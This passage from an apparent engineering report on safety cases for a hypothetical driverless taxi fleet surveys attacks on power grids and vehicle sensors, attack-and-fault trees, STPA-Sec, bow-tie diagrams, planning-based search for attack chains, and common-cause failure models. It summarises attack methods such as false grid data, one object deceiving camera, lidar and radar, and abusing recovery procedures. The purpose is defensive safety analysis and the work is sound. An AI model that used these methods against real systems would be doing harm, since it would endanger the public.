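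The number of sites attacked was a poor measure of the harm. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but went on generating. Security software blocked the destructive program at the large plant, and staff at the small one kept the heat on. According to CERT Polska, even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. CERT Polska also learned that operators commonly reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password might give access to many of them. Shared passwords therefore belong in a safety case's dependency table, along with shared servers.

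### Caracas, 3 January 2026

Parts of Caracas lost power while US forces were capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said the lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command and Space Command had layered different effects to support the raid. Many news outlets concluded that a cyberattack had caused the blackout. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* points out that neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed this.

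The physical damage is much better documented. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in conflicts, gives exact locations for two damaged substations. It also reproduces a statement in which the state power company said the attack put four transmission lines out of service. Videos show damage at a third substation, on a military base. Grid and military specialists told CyberScoop that the visible damage could account for the outages without any cyberattack.

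Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* presents the opposite case. Power failed only in the areas of the operation, the lights went out without flickering, and several substations were working again within two hours. Gary Barlet, a former cyber officer in the US Air Force, argued that bombed equipment would not have recovered so quickly. But in CyberScoop's article, a Venezuelan systems engineer also describes outages of a couple of hours, which experts in the same article consider consistent with physical damage.

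The power company's statement of 4 January lists dozens of districts that still had no power, which fits broken equipment better than a remote shutdown. A cyberattack may still have caused the shorter outages. RUSI mentions other possibilities, including graphite bombs, which are designed to disable electrical grids, and a network that had been failing for years.

The Caracas blackout almost certainly coincided with the raid, but how much of it was caused by a cyberattack is unknown and may remain so. An industry analyst told Axios that the power company might not have the data to settle the question. The blackout is good evidence that an attacker can time a power cut to a physical operation, but it does little to show that software alone can black out a city on demand.

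### Iran, 28 February 2026

Eight weeks later, the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, and General Caine described Cyber Command and Space Command as the "first movers". Diálogo Américas, a US military magazine, reports that the two commands affected Iranian radar and communications before more than 100 aircraft arrived at 9:45 am Tehran time. On this account, the cyber and space operations prepared the way for the air strikes. But the sequence comes from officials on one side, and both Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) and Breaking Defense (2026) note that Caine gave little detail.

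A more specific example comes from the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that a cyber operation disrupted mobile phones near Khamenei's compound so that his bodyguards could not receive a warning. That would be a clear example of a preparatory attack, though the public evidence for it is press reporting. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* repeats the account but describes early reporting on the operation as speculative at best.

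A compromised prayer app is easier to confirm because its users received the messages, the first just after the bombing began. Nobody has officially confirmed who sent them, according to *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

The loss of communications is harder to explain because it had several possible causes. About four hours into the attack, the Iranian government shut down the internet nationwide. CSIS reports that connectivity fell to 4% of normal, and that some accounts blame part of the loss on bombed cables. Anyone measuring only connectivity could not tell a cyberattack from the government's shutdown.

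Uren infers from these events that cyber operations are most useful in the first few hours of a war. Timing also matters for a safety case that relies on average availability. A radio link that works 99.9% of the time can still be down for almost nine hours a year, and an attacker needs it down only for the few hours, or seconds, when the vehicle depends on it.

None of the attackers in these cases was targeting a civilian vehicle. The closest example, reported by CSIS, is interference with satellite positioning and ship-tracking signals that affected more than 1,100 ships around the Gulf. Nobody had established who was responsible, and the ships may not have been the target. An attack on something else could similarly cause a taxi fleet to lose its phone network, power and satellite time together. An analyst can include that combination without deciding whether anybody would want to attack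 a taxi.

### Hiding damage to a power grid

None of these cases provides clear public evidence that false data hid physical damage. Researchers have studied this kind of attack in simulated grids, where a "bus" is a point at which power lines meet.

Elias and colleagues used four standard test grids with 30 to 118 buses. In each, they removed one power line and blocked all measurements from the surrounding area, about 10% of the buses. They then asked a neural network to identify the missing line. With complete data, its F1 score, which falls with both missed outages and false alarms, was between 89% and 99%. With the local measurements blocked, it was below 12% on every grid and 0.6% on the largest.

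The collapse is partly a result of the test setup, which replaced blocked measurements with zeros that the network could not distinguish from real readings of zero. Adding a module that used information about which measurements were missing raised the score above 81%, even with up to 20% of the data blocked. This remedy requires the operator to know which data to distrust, which is a fair assumption when measurements stop arriving but not when false ones replace them.

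The experiment left out false measurements because Elias and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding to forge values that obey the physics of the grid. But Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HKD-ACPA*, combined blocked and false data in simulation. Among cases in which the detector had previously found every attacked line, the combined attack hid at least one of those lines in 74% of cases on a 30-bus grid and 46% on a 118-bus grid. A safety case should therefore not rule out false data merely because it is difficult to produce.

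*Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) warns that even after operators detect a data attack, they may be unable to see part of their grid, and a local physical attack there could spread before they notice its effects. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) recommends analysing network traffic and physical measurements together, but notes that datasets containing both are rare. A similar check for the taxi would compare the brakes' health report with how quickly the car slows down.

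### Deceiving several sensors at once

Research on driverless cars has concentrated on one sensor at a time. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found only six that interfered at the stage where the car combines its sensors. Most of the 48 used recorded data or simulation, and only some included physical tests. Studies of attacks on lidar and radar mostly assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the system. Sixteen studies proposed combining sensors as a defence, often without evidence that it would withstand the attack in question.

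Khan and Hasan tested their attack only on recorded data. They added a false car or pedestrian, 20 to 40 metres ahead, to both the camera image and the lidar readings of 400 street scenes. The detection software accepted 342 of the false objects (85.5%), with rates of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians. The 85.5% is the conditional probability that the software accepts a false object given that someone has already deceived both sensors. It is not the success rate of an attack on the road, because the experiment did not measure how often anyone could deceive both sensors on a moving car in sunlight.

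In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) used a real vehicle as a testbed. They describe synchronising separate attacks on the camera, lidar and radar for long enough as "almost mission impossible", so they designed a single kind of object that affects all three. Two of these small objects continuously hid the vehicle ahead from the car's perception system, and tests with Baidu's Apollo driving software indicated that the deception could lead to a collision.

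Such an object is a deliberately built common cause of failure. A safety case that assumes a separate attack on each sensor would count three attacks, but this one object can deceive all three sensors. Zhu and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the software and a free choice of road, weather and target. Their result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a random street, although an attacker needs only one street where the object works.

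The two experiments also bear on different claims. Khan and Hasan's false objects would make a car brake unnecessarily, whereas Zhu and colleagues hid a real vehicle, so the car might fail to brake. Only the hidden vehicle threatens the taxi's figure of 1 in 1,000,000. The taxi's monitor brakes on lidar data alone, so an attacker can cause a false stop by deceiving only the lidar but must deceive both the lidar and the cameras to hide a pedestrian.

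### Whether AI makes attacks cheaper

AI is making ordinary computer intrusions faster. In a review of industry reports from March 2026, Uren notes that CrowdStrike, a security company, found that intruders took an average of half an hour to move from their first point of access to another part of the victim's network, down from 48 minutes a year earlier and almost 100 minutes in 2021. Another company, ReliaQuest, saw data theft begin within six minutes in its fastest case, compared with four hours in 2024. Uren attributes only part of the change to AI, and concludes that attackers were using it to speed up familiar techniques, not to invent new ones.

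These figures come from business networks, but they justify assuming that more people can gain access and that they will need less time once inside. A safety case that relies on security staff noticing an intruder within a day already looks weak when attackers need half an hour on average. The figures are not evidence that AI has made it easier to deceive a moving car from the roadside or to time a power cut to a missile strike. AI models have improved since March 2026, so a developer should look for newer evidence before relying on the conclusion that attackers have no new techniques.

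### Choosing an assumption for the taxi

An assumption about coordinated attacks is too weak if developers can still multiply the channels' failure probabilities as before, for example because the attacker can affect only one channel and only at random moments. It is too strong if no design could withstand the assumed attack, since developers then can't use it to choose between designs. This table lists suggested assumptions between these extremes for a fleet in a city at peace.

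| Part | Too weak | Workable | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Steal customer data | Cause a collision or block streets | Any harm at all |
| Access | One sensor on one car | Any one shared item in the dependency table, or the roadside near a car | Every company system and the inside of every car |
| Knowledge | None | Whatever a buyer of the same equipment could learn | All code, passwords and staff rotas |
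| Channels reached | One | Every channel that needs the shared item | All of them |
| Timing | Random | Can wait for any event that the public can observe | Exact, on every channel, for as long as the attacker likes |

The limit of one shared item is a judgement, but some evidence supports it. Zhu and colleagues affected three sensors with one kind of object, and reused passwords may have given attackers access to many of the Polish sites. The attackers in Caracas and Iran, who appear to have combined several unrelated means, were states with aircraft and missiles. The safety case for a fleet operating near a war would need to assume at least two unrelated losses at once.

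The assumption that the attacker knows a lot about the vehicle follows Zhu and colleagues, who point out that some companies publish their driving software and that an attacker can buy the same model of car and take it apart. The attacker is also assumed to choose when to strike, which takes almost no effort because anyone can see fog or read about a blackout. Later sections calculate how much this timing adds to the risk.

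The safety case still needs a reason and a plan for each attack the assumption excludes. The taxi's developer might exclude separate attacks on the cameras and the lidar that stay synchronised on a moving car, because Khan and Hasan simulated only the result of such attacks. The case should then record that the exclusion ends if anybody carries out a successful road test. The developer might also exclude missile strikes because the company would suspend its service. The reviewer should then ask who gives that order and whether it would reach the cars without a phone network.

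Under the workable assumption, an attacker who controls the taxi's shared update server could disable both the driving system and the monitor, then wait for fog. The developer has to separate the two update routes, show that a false update cannot take effect, or stop claiming the 1 in 1,000,000 figure against this attacker.

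## Tracing chains that cross between the channels

An attacker who makes the taxi stop for an imaginary obstacle has not yet hurt anyone. Under the company's instructions, the taxi then waits for remote staff, who open a session and release the brake, and a technician may later connect a diagnostic computer. Each of these safety responses can change what a later fault or attack can reach. A dependency search finds what the channels share but does not put events in order. Engineers draw diagrams of causes and consequences to do that, and safety and security teams usually draw different ones.

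### Three diagrams and what each leaves out

A fault tree starts from a harmful event and works back to its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. A small tree for the taxi might look like this.

- The taxi fails to brake for a pedestrian (OR)
  - The brakes do not respond
  - Neither channel orders braking (AND)
    - The driving system misses the pedestrian
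    - The monitor misses the pedestrian

The fault tree yields minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the event at the top. This tree has two such sets. One contains only the brake failure, and the other contains both misses. A reviewer looks first for sets with only one item, because nothing backs that item up.

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) points out that standard fault trees treat the causes at the bottom as independent. An analyst who draws the two misses as separate causes has therefore accepted sub-claim 3 of the taxi's safety case. Putting "dense fog" under both misses would create a new single-item cut set, but only if the analyst had thought of fog. The tree also ends when the taxi fails to brake, so it omits what anybody does afterwards.

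An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as the taxi stopping in a traffic lane, through a series of barriers, which are measures meant to prevent or limit harm. In this example, the tree branches on whether the hazard lights come on, whether remote staff answer within two minutes, and whether the taxi can then reach the kerb. These three yes-or-no questions give up to eight paths, each with an outcome such as "recovered" or "still blocking the lane". The tree does not show why the taxi stopped. A path labelled "recovered" can also leave the taxi in a different condition from before, for example with the remote session still open.

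An attack graph records what each step of an attack needs and what it makes possible. Suppose a stolen password gives access to the company's maintenance network, which leads to the diagnostic computer at the depot. An attacker could then change the settings of any taxi connected to that computer. If every taxi is out on the road, the graph ends at the diagnostic computer, and a security analyst could reasonably mark the taxis as unreachable. But the graph leaves out the possibility that a fault would bring a taxi into the depot, where a technician would connect it to the computer.

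A chain of events can span all three diagrams without any one diagram showing the whole chain. For example, a false obstacle stops the taxi, the recovery procedure connects the taxi to the diagnostic computer, and altered settings later prevent it from braking.

### Attack-and-fault trees

An attack tree has the same shape as a fault tree, with the attacker's goal at the top. An attack-and-fault tree places attack trees under the causes in a fault tree. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that crashes into a person. The crash can happen because a rotor is damaged or because the drone's path is out of control. The path can go out of control because of a miscalculation or because control messages get lost, and messages can get lost because of a poor connection or because an attacker floods the receiving computer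 with traffic.

Trees like this soon become too large to draw. Pekaric and colleagues consider it infeasible to build them by hand for realistic systems, so they wrote software that generates them from fault trees, a description of the drone's data flows and software, and a public database of known vulnerabilities. The software expanded a hand-drawn fault tree for injury to a person from 33 nodes to 1,845. The whole run took about 15 minutes. The software searched the database loosely, so it probably inflated the tree with vulnerabilities that did not apply. Of seven experts at a workshop on the method, six rated it relevant overall, but six were neutral about whether it was applicable.

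The direction of the links matters more than the size of the tree. Kolb and colleagues found that plain combinations, where attack trees refine the causes in a fault tree, can show an attack causing a fault but not a fault making an attack possible. More elaborate versions, with gates for the order of events, can represent dependence in both directions. Even so, Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that attack-and-fault trees cannot model the state a system is in, so there is no natural way to include "the taxi is in a remote session". They address this by generating a new tree whenever the drone's components or data flows change. One of their experts warned that changing a system while it operates opens "a whole additional world of possibilities and attacks".

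Other extensions add detail without removing this limit. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) adds countermeasures, so a reviewer can see which defence is meant to block which branch. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) keeps the measures of safety and security separate, so it produces a set of trade-offs rather than the single worst attack that a simpler analysis would give.

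An attack-and-fault tree is worth building when the harmful event is well defined and already has a fault tree. The taxi's braking function meets both conditions, and an analyst could draw the upper levels of the tree in an afternoon. The full tree, with every known software vulnerability, is worth building only if a program generates it, because the next update would make a hand-drawn one obsolete.

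### Control-based analysis

Some accidents happen even though nothing has broken, so Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for inadequate control instead of failed parts. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. For every command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller gives it, withholds it, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The last step is to look for what could cause each harmful case. STPA-Sec, the version that includes security, which *UniSTPA* (2025) traces to Young and Leveson, adds deliberate causes to this step.

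For example, remote staff give the command "release the brake" after an emergency stop. The command is unsafe if somebody is standing in front of the taxi. Staff might give it anyway because the picture on their screen is old, the cameras are dirty or somebody has tampered with the image. The analyst finds the dangerous command before having to decide whether its cause is an accident or an attack, which suits a company whose safety and security teams rarely meet.

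*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared STPA plus STPA-Sec with two other methods on a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship. A method that examined one component at a time mostly found single failures, such as a lost connection. STPA also found dangerous interactions, such as an operator setting a route and launch position when the dock had withheld permission because other ships were leaving. The first three steps of STPA took 42 hours, 30 of them spent drawing the control structure, while the first three steps of the component method took 18.

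Torkildson and colleagues caution that the methods start from different inputs, so the hours are not directly comparable. They also tried the component method first, so they may have known the boat better by the time they reached STPA. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* avoided this problem by having two independent teams analyse the same conceptual autonomous ship, each with a different method. It concluded by proposing a combination of the two.

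*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019) observes that when STPA is combined with STPA-Sec, the security analysis comes after the safety analysis, as part of the search for causes. If the safety team never listed "connect the diagnostic computer" as a command, the security team may not examine it. Successors such as STPA-SafeSec cover more of the network, and one version for connected vehicles adds a standard list of threats and a probability model. According to *UniSTPA*, though, work on autonomous driving has concentrated on particular modules of conventional systems and lacks a comprehensive analysis of end-to-end systems, in which learned software handles everything from sensing to driving.

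STPA-Sec is most useful early in a design, when it is still easy to change who controls what, or when people and several machines share control, as in remote assistance. Analysts still do most of the work by hand, so repeating the whole analysis after every software patch would waste their time. They can instead keep the control diagram and re-examine only the commands that the patch affects.

### Bow-tie diagrams

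A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Kolb and colleagues describe it as a fault tree joined to an event tree. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right to limit the harm. An escalation factor is a condition that weakens a barrier, such as overdue maintenance, a tired operator or a storm that strains several systems at once.

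*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) has a bow-tie diagram for the gate that releases excess water from a dam, with loss of control of the gate as the central event. Its barriers include intrusion detection, checks on the sensor data and operator alarms, each shown as separate protection. If all three run on the same network, one intruder could weaken them all, and the usual procedure for drawing a bow-tie doesn't require anyone to check for this.

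They also recount a real intrusion in April 2025, when hackers opened the floodgates of the Lake Risevatnet dam in Norway. About 7.2 million litres of water escaped over four hours before the operators noticed. The control page was reachable from the internet and had a weak password. Nobody was hurt, largely because the river was well below flood capacity. High water would be an escalation factor on a bow-tie diagram, and an attacker can wait for it.

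Analysts can attach attack trees to the left side of a bow-tie, but Kolb and colleagues found the same one-way limit there as in plain attack-and-fault trees. The diagram's strength is that managers and regulators can follow it without training, as Frempong-Kore and colleagues found. It is therefore useful for explaining the results of a more thorough analysis, but a poor choice as the only search for hazards. Listing the items each barrier needs from the dependency table beside that barrier would make the taxi's bow-tie less misleading. Readers would then be unlikely to mistake two barriers marked "update server" for independent ones.

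### The safety check that made a rupture possible

Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 joint safety and security methods and found that all of them merged older techniques without adding notation for how the two interact. The largest tree in the case studies they compared had 24 gates. They did mention one way to exploit a safety response, by setting off a fire alarm so that a locked door opens. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search for such routes automatically.

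The method turns every relevant fact into a statement that is either true or false, such as "the pressure sensor has failed" or "the workstation is live". It treats each attack step, fault and safety response as an action, and lists which statements must be true before the action can happen and which ones the action makes true or false. Because all three kinds of action use the same statements, a safety response can create the conditions an attack step needs even if nobody has drawn a link between them.

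Finding how an accident could happen then becomes a planning problem, a standard type of problem in artificial intelligence. The analyst gives a planning program the starting conditions, the possible actions and a goal, which here is the accident the analyst wants to prevent. The program then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Podder and colleagues tried this on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that engineers use as a standard test case, with a control network running on virtual machines. They modelled 32 faults, each with a response procedure of five or six barriers, making about 190 barriers in all. The attacker started with a foothold in the office network and aimed to rupture the reactor.

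With only attacks and faults in the model, the program found a way to disturb the reactor's pressure but no route to a rupture. The researchers then added the safety responses. When a pressure sensor failed, the procedure relied on an alarm appearing and an operator recognising it. Someone then had to inspect the controller's program from an engineering workstation, which had been offline until the inspection connected it to the network.

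This made one new statement true, which let the program find a complete route. The attacker could reach the workstation and use it to change the pressure settings, after which two further faults led to the rupture. Every vulnerability the route needed was already in the original attack graph. The response could still have looked like a normal recovery to the operators.

In the model, an operator who skipped the inspection was safer from this attack than one who followed the procedure. The inspection is still worth keeping because it is meant to find errors in the controller's program. Podder and colleagues recommend isolating the workstation during diagnosis or protecting it with additional security controls. When they made the workstation unreachable in the model, a checking program confirmed that the original attack route failed at the step where the attacker had to find it.

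Showing that one attack route no longer works is weaker evidence than a search that finds no route, because the attacker might have another way in. Podder and colleagues therefore also describe running the planner again after a fix. A reviewer should ask for the result of that second search.

The plant model took only 0.8 seconds to solve on an Apple computer with 24 GB of memory. Podder and colleagues also tested 192 artificial models, the slowest of which took about 27 minutes. Doubling the length of the route multiplied the time by roughly eight, and they put the practical limit at about 5,000 steps for a half-hour search. The number of times a chain could cycle through attacks, faults and responses had the largest effect on computing time.

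Preparing the model takes more judgement. The researchers used a language model to extract facts from technical reports, then had experts check them. Their wording has to match across the three parts. If the safety procedure made "the workstation is live" true but the attack graph required "the engineering computer is reachable", the program would treat these as unrelated and miss the route.

Podder and colleagues prove that the search finds a route whenever one exists in the model, but this guarantee does not extend to the plant itself. Their attacker uses only known vulnerabilities, so finding no route is no evidence about undiscovered flaws. An analyst can partly address this by starting the search with the assumption that the attacker already controls one shared item, regardless of which flaw allowed it. For the taxi, this matches the workable attacker assumption.

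The model also fixes at the start whether each response works or fails. Podder and colleagues ran all 64 combinations of outcomes for one six-barrier procedure. These cover an operator who skips a step but not one who completes it 20 minutes late. Steps have an order but no duration, so the result is the same whether the workstation stays connected for ten minutes or a week. The search shows that a rupture is possible but does not estimate its probability.

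The physical evidence is also limited. The researchers replayed the route step by step on their test bench, which makes it more credible than a diagram alone, but the plant was simulated and they described only one procedure in detail. The results don't show how many real plants have such a route, and the study did not include a vehicle. The method can still be applied to a vehicle because it needs only a list of actions with their conditions and effects.

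### Tracing the taxi's safety responses

When a driverless car can no longer drive safely, it usually performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally ends in a stop. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that less motion means less risk. This assumption often holds on a quiet street. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that the stopped car is only in the least risky condition available at the time, which on a motorway may mean standing in a live lane. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) goes further and does not count a stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle makes it without analysing its surroundings.

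Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle that has stopped may move off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for this stage in the EU, German, Swiss or US requirements they examined. They listed nearly 30 reasons for stopping, then worked through five in brainstorming sessions. Many of the resulting chains ended with the car temporarily returning to the road, sometimes with part of its driving system still defective.

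The remote operator needs a protected radio link and live data, and most of that data comes from the car that has just had a fault. The link could drop halfway through a move and leave the car in a worse place. A lost radio connection is also one of the listed reasons for stopping, so the same failure could both stop the car and cut off the operator. Zhu Xichan suspected this combination in Wuhan.

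An analyst can write out the Safety Graph method's statements and actions by hand for a short chain. Suppose the taxi's monitor holds the brake after an emergency stop, and when remote staff release the brake, the monitor stays suspended until they close the session. These details, like the others about the taxi, are invented.

| Action | Kind | What must already be true | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
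| The lidar reports an obstacle that is not there | Attack | The attacker is beside the road | The monitor brakes |
| The taxi stops and asks for help | Safety response | The monitor has braked | The taxi is waiting for staff |
| Staff see a clear road and release the brake | Safety response | The taxi is waiting, and its camera images reach the staff | The monitor is suspended, and the taxi can move |
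| The cameras miss a real pedestrian in low sun | Fault | A pedestrian steps out | Neither the driving system nor the staff see the pedestrian |
| The taxi moves off and hits the pedestrian | Accident | The monitor is suspended, and nobody has seen the pedestrian | The taxi has caused harm |

Once the analysis includes the safety responses, a false obstacle that had seemed to threaten only traffic flow becomes the first step towards a missed pedestrian, and the attacker has to deceive only the lidar. The taxi is without its second channel during the session, so the driving system's 1 in 1,000 is the best figure that can be claimed in the safety case, even if the two channels are fully independent. An ordinary lidar fault could start the same chain without an attacker.

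The remote staff look through the same cameras as the driving system, so they do not replace the monitor as a check. The chain breaks if the monitor stays active throughout the session and limits the taxi to walking pace. Staff could ask it to repeat its scan but could not switch it off. A taxi with a persistent false reading would then have to stay where it is until somebody arrived. On a fast road, waiting might be the more dangerous choice, and Kröger and Brettin recognise that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. The safety case should specify which roads the rule applies to.

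The taxi's closest equivalent to the plant's workstation is the diagnostic computer at the depot. A technician connects it because something has gone wrong, and while it is connected, the taxi can be reached from the maintenance network. As at the plant, the technician should use a computer isolated from that network, and the taxi should return to service only after someone has checked that the connection is closed and the approved settings are in place.

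An emergency update can cause a more widespread failure because it reaches every taxi. Suppose the company discovers a security flaw and sends out a correction within hours, perhaps after shortened tests. Because the driving system and the monitor share an update server, a mistake in the correction could disable both, just as a malicious update could.

Delaying a security patch also carries risk. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) describes a model of connected vehicles in which attacks can cause faults and faults can weaken defences. In the model, timely security patches reduced the chance of a joint failure. That is a good reason not to leave a known flaw open for months, although a mathematical model can't show how a particular company should deliver its patches.

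The company could update the two computers at different times, with the taxi parked, and leave the second unchanged until the first has passed its tests. If the flaw affects both computers, the company may have to take taxis out of service in the meantime. It should also trace the update procedure in advance, assuming that the server is already sending false software. Any new version changes the list of possible actions, so an analyst has to run the search again after the update. An analyst who has kept the model up to date can do that before the taxis go back on the road.

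## Calculating the chance of accidental joint failure

Tracing a chain shows that both of the taxi's channels could fail together, but not how often. The taxi's safety case multiplies two failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 to estimate that both channels fail together in 1 in 1,000,000 demands. Several models can replace that multiplication. Each is based on a different assumption about why failures coincide, and that assumption also determines what evidence the developer has to collect.

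### The beta-factor model

The simplest model uses one extra number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a channel's failures that come from a common cause. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits it to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. The model assumes that a common cause makes every channel fail and that all other failures are independent. If each channel fails on a demand with probability q, then

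P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

For the taxi, q is 0.001. With an illustrative β of 0.05, the common-cause term is 0.00005 and the independent term is less than 0.000001. The total is about 0.000051, or 1 in 20,000 demands, which is 51 times the figure in the safety case.

If a taxi meets one demand in every 100 hours of driving, both channels fail together 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A fleet of 800 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would then miss an obstacle about once every eight months. If the channels failed independently, the fleet would miss one about once every 34 years.

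Almost all of the risk comes from the term βq. Making both channels ten times more reliable would therefore make joint failure only ten times rarer if β stayed the same, compared with a hundred times rarer if the channels failed independently. Even a β of 0.001 doubles the joint failure rate, so the taxi's claim holds only if the channels have no common cause of failure.

β is very close to the chance that the monitor fails on a demand that the driving system has also failed. In the fog example at the start, that chance was one in ten, so fog alone gave the taxi a β of about 0.1.

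### Shocks that hit several parts at once

Computers and radio links run continuously, so an analyst also needs to know whether they will be down at the same time. The Marshall–Olkin model, named after two statisticians, attributes every outage to a shock that arrives at random. Some shocks hit one part and others hit several together. Suppose that shocks to the taxi's first computer arrive at rate λ₁, shocks to the second at rate λ₂ and shocks to both at rate λ₁₂. If nobody repairs anything, the chance that both are down after t hours is

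1 − e^(−(λ₁+λ₁₂)t) − e^(−(λ₂+λ₁₂)t) + e^(−(λ₁+λ₂+λ₁₂)t)

Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and 5% of those failures come from shared shocks such as a voltage drop in the main battery. After a ten-hour shift, the chance that both are down is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, the same as in the beta-factor model. If a failed computer gives no warning and nobody checks for 1,000 hours, the chance rises to 1.3%, about 260 times as high. More than half of that comes from the computers failing separately, which is more likely over the longer period. Checking both computers before every shift would remove most of this risk without changing the design.

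With three or more parts, β for each pair is no longer enough to calculate the chance that they all fail together. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares models set to the same pairwise β, which give the same joint failure probability for every pair of components but different probabilities for larger groups. For example, take three channels that each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, with shared shocks that hit any given pair on 1 demand in 20,000. All three fail together on 1 demand in 20,000 if every shared shock hits all three, but on only about 1 in 7 million if each shared shock hits just two. A developer who adds a third sensor therefore has to find out which causes affect all three.

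The same applies to a fleet. A β measured on the two computers inside one car would not have predicted how many cars the San Francisco substation fire affected.

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), a report for the US nuclear regulator, distinguishes lethal shocks from non-lethal ones. A lethal shock disables every part, as a flood in the computer bay might. A non-lethal shock, such as the fog in the earlier example, gives each part some chance of failing.

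### Demands that are hard for every design

Fog is only one of many conditions that make a demand harder. In a NASA report on software, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave every possible input its own level of difficulty, θ. This is the proportion of programs that would fail on that input, out of all the programs that developers might have written for the task. They assumed that developers work separately, so two programs fail independently on any particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

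E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The term E[θ]² is the chance of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and is never negative. Separately written programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose that the taxi's two channels each fail with probability 0.0001 on 99% of demands. On the other 1%, perhaps those with low sun and heavy spray, each fails with probability 0.0901. The average is still 0.001, but

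E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.0901² ≈ 8.1 × 10⁻⁵

Joint failure is 81 times more likely than estimated in the safety case, even though nothing has broken and the two teams may have had no contact. As in the fog example, most of the driving system's failures happen on demands that are also hard for the monitor.

The result depends on where the taxi drives. In a city with no hard demands, each channel would fail on 1 demand in 10,000 and the failures would be independent. Tests there would not show how often both channels fail together in other cities. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation figure could capture this, because the chance of a shared failure varies with the input. β likewise can summarise the risk for only one mix of demands, so the developer has to estimate it again when the taxi moves to a new city.

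Nobody could measure θ for an ordinary software project, because that would take a large number of separately written programs. But developers of neural networks can train 20 versions of a network from different starting points and record how many miss each pedestrian in a test set. This shows which demands are hard for that training method, though different ones may be hard for the monitor.

### Designs that fail on different demands

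Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty, θA or θB, and the chance that both fail is

E[θA θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

If the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard for the cameras, another 1% are hard for the lidar, and none are hard for both. With the same probabilities as before, both channels fail on about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ of demands, a fifth of the figure for independent failures.

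This advantage disappears if even one in 100 of the cameras' hard demands is also hard for the lidar, because the chance of joint failure then returns to 1 in 1,000,000. If half of them are hard for both, the chance is 41 times higher.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They accept that different sensors reduce the correlation between physical faults, but warn that this does not extend to design faults in the software that interprets the readings. The taxi's separate sensors help when a lens cracks, but may not help it detect a person lying in the road if neither team thought to test for that.

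Littlewood and colleagues also point out that building two programs with different methods can be less safe than building both with the better method. The program built with the second method may fail on different demands from the first, but fail too often for that difference to compensate.

### Experiments with separately written programs

The best-known test of independence dates from 1986, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people at two universities each write the same missile-interception program. Over a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still about ten times more reliable on average than single versions, but some groups did worse than some single versions. The average gain is therefore weak evidence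 about any particular pair of channels.

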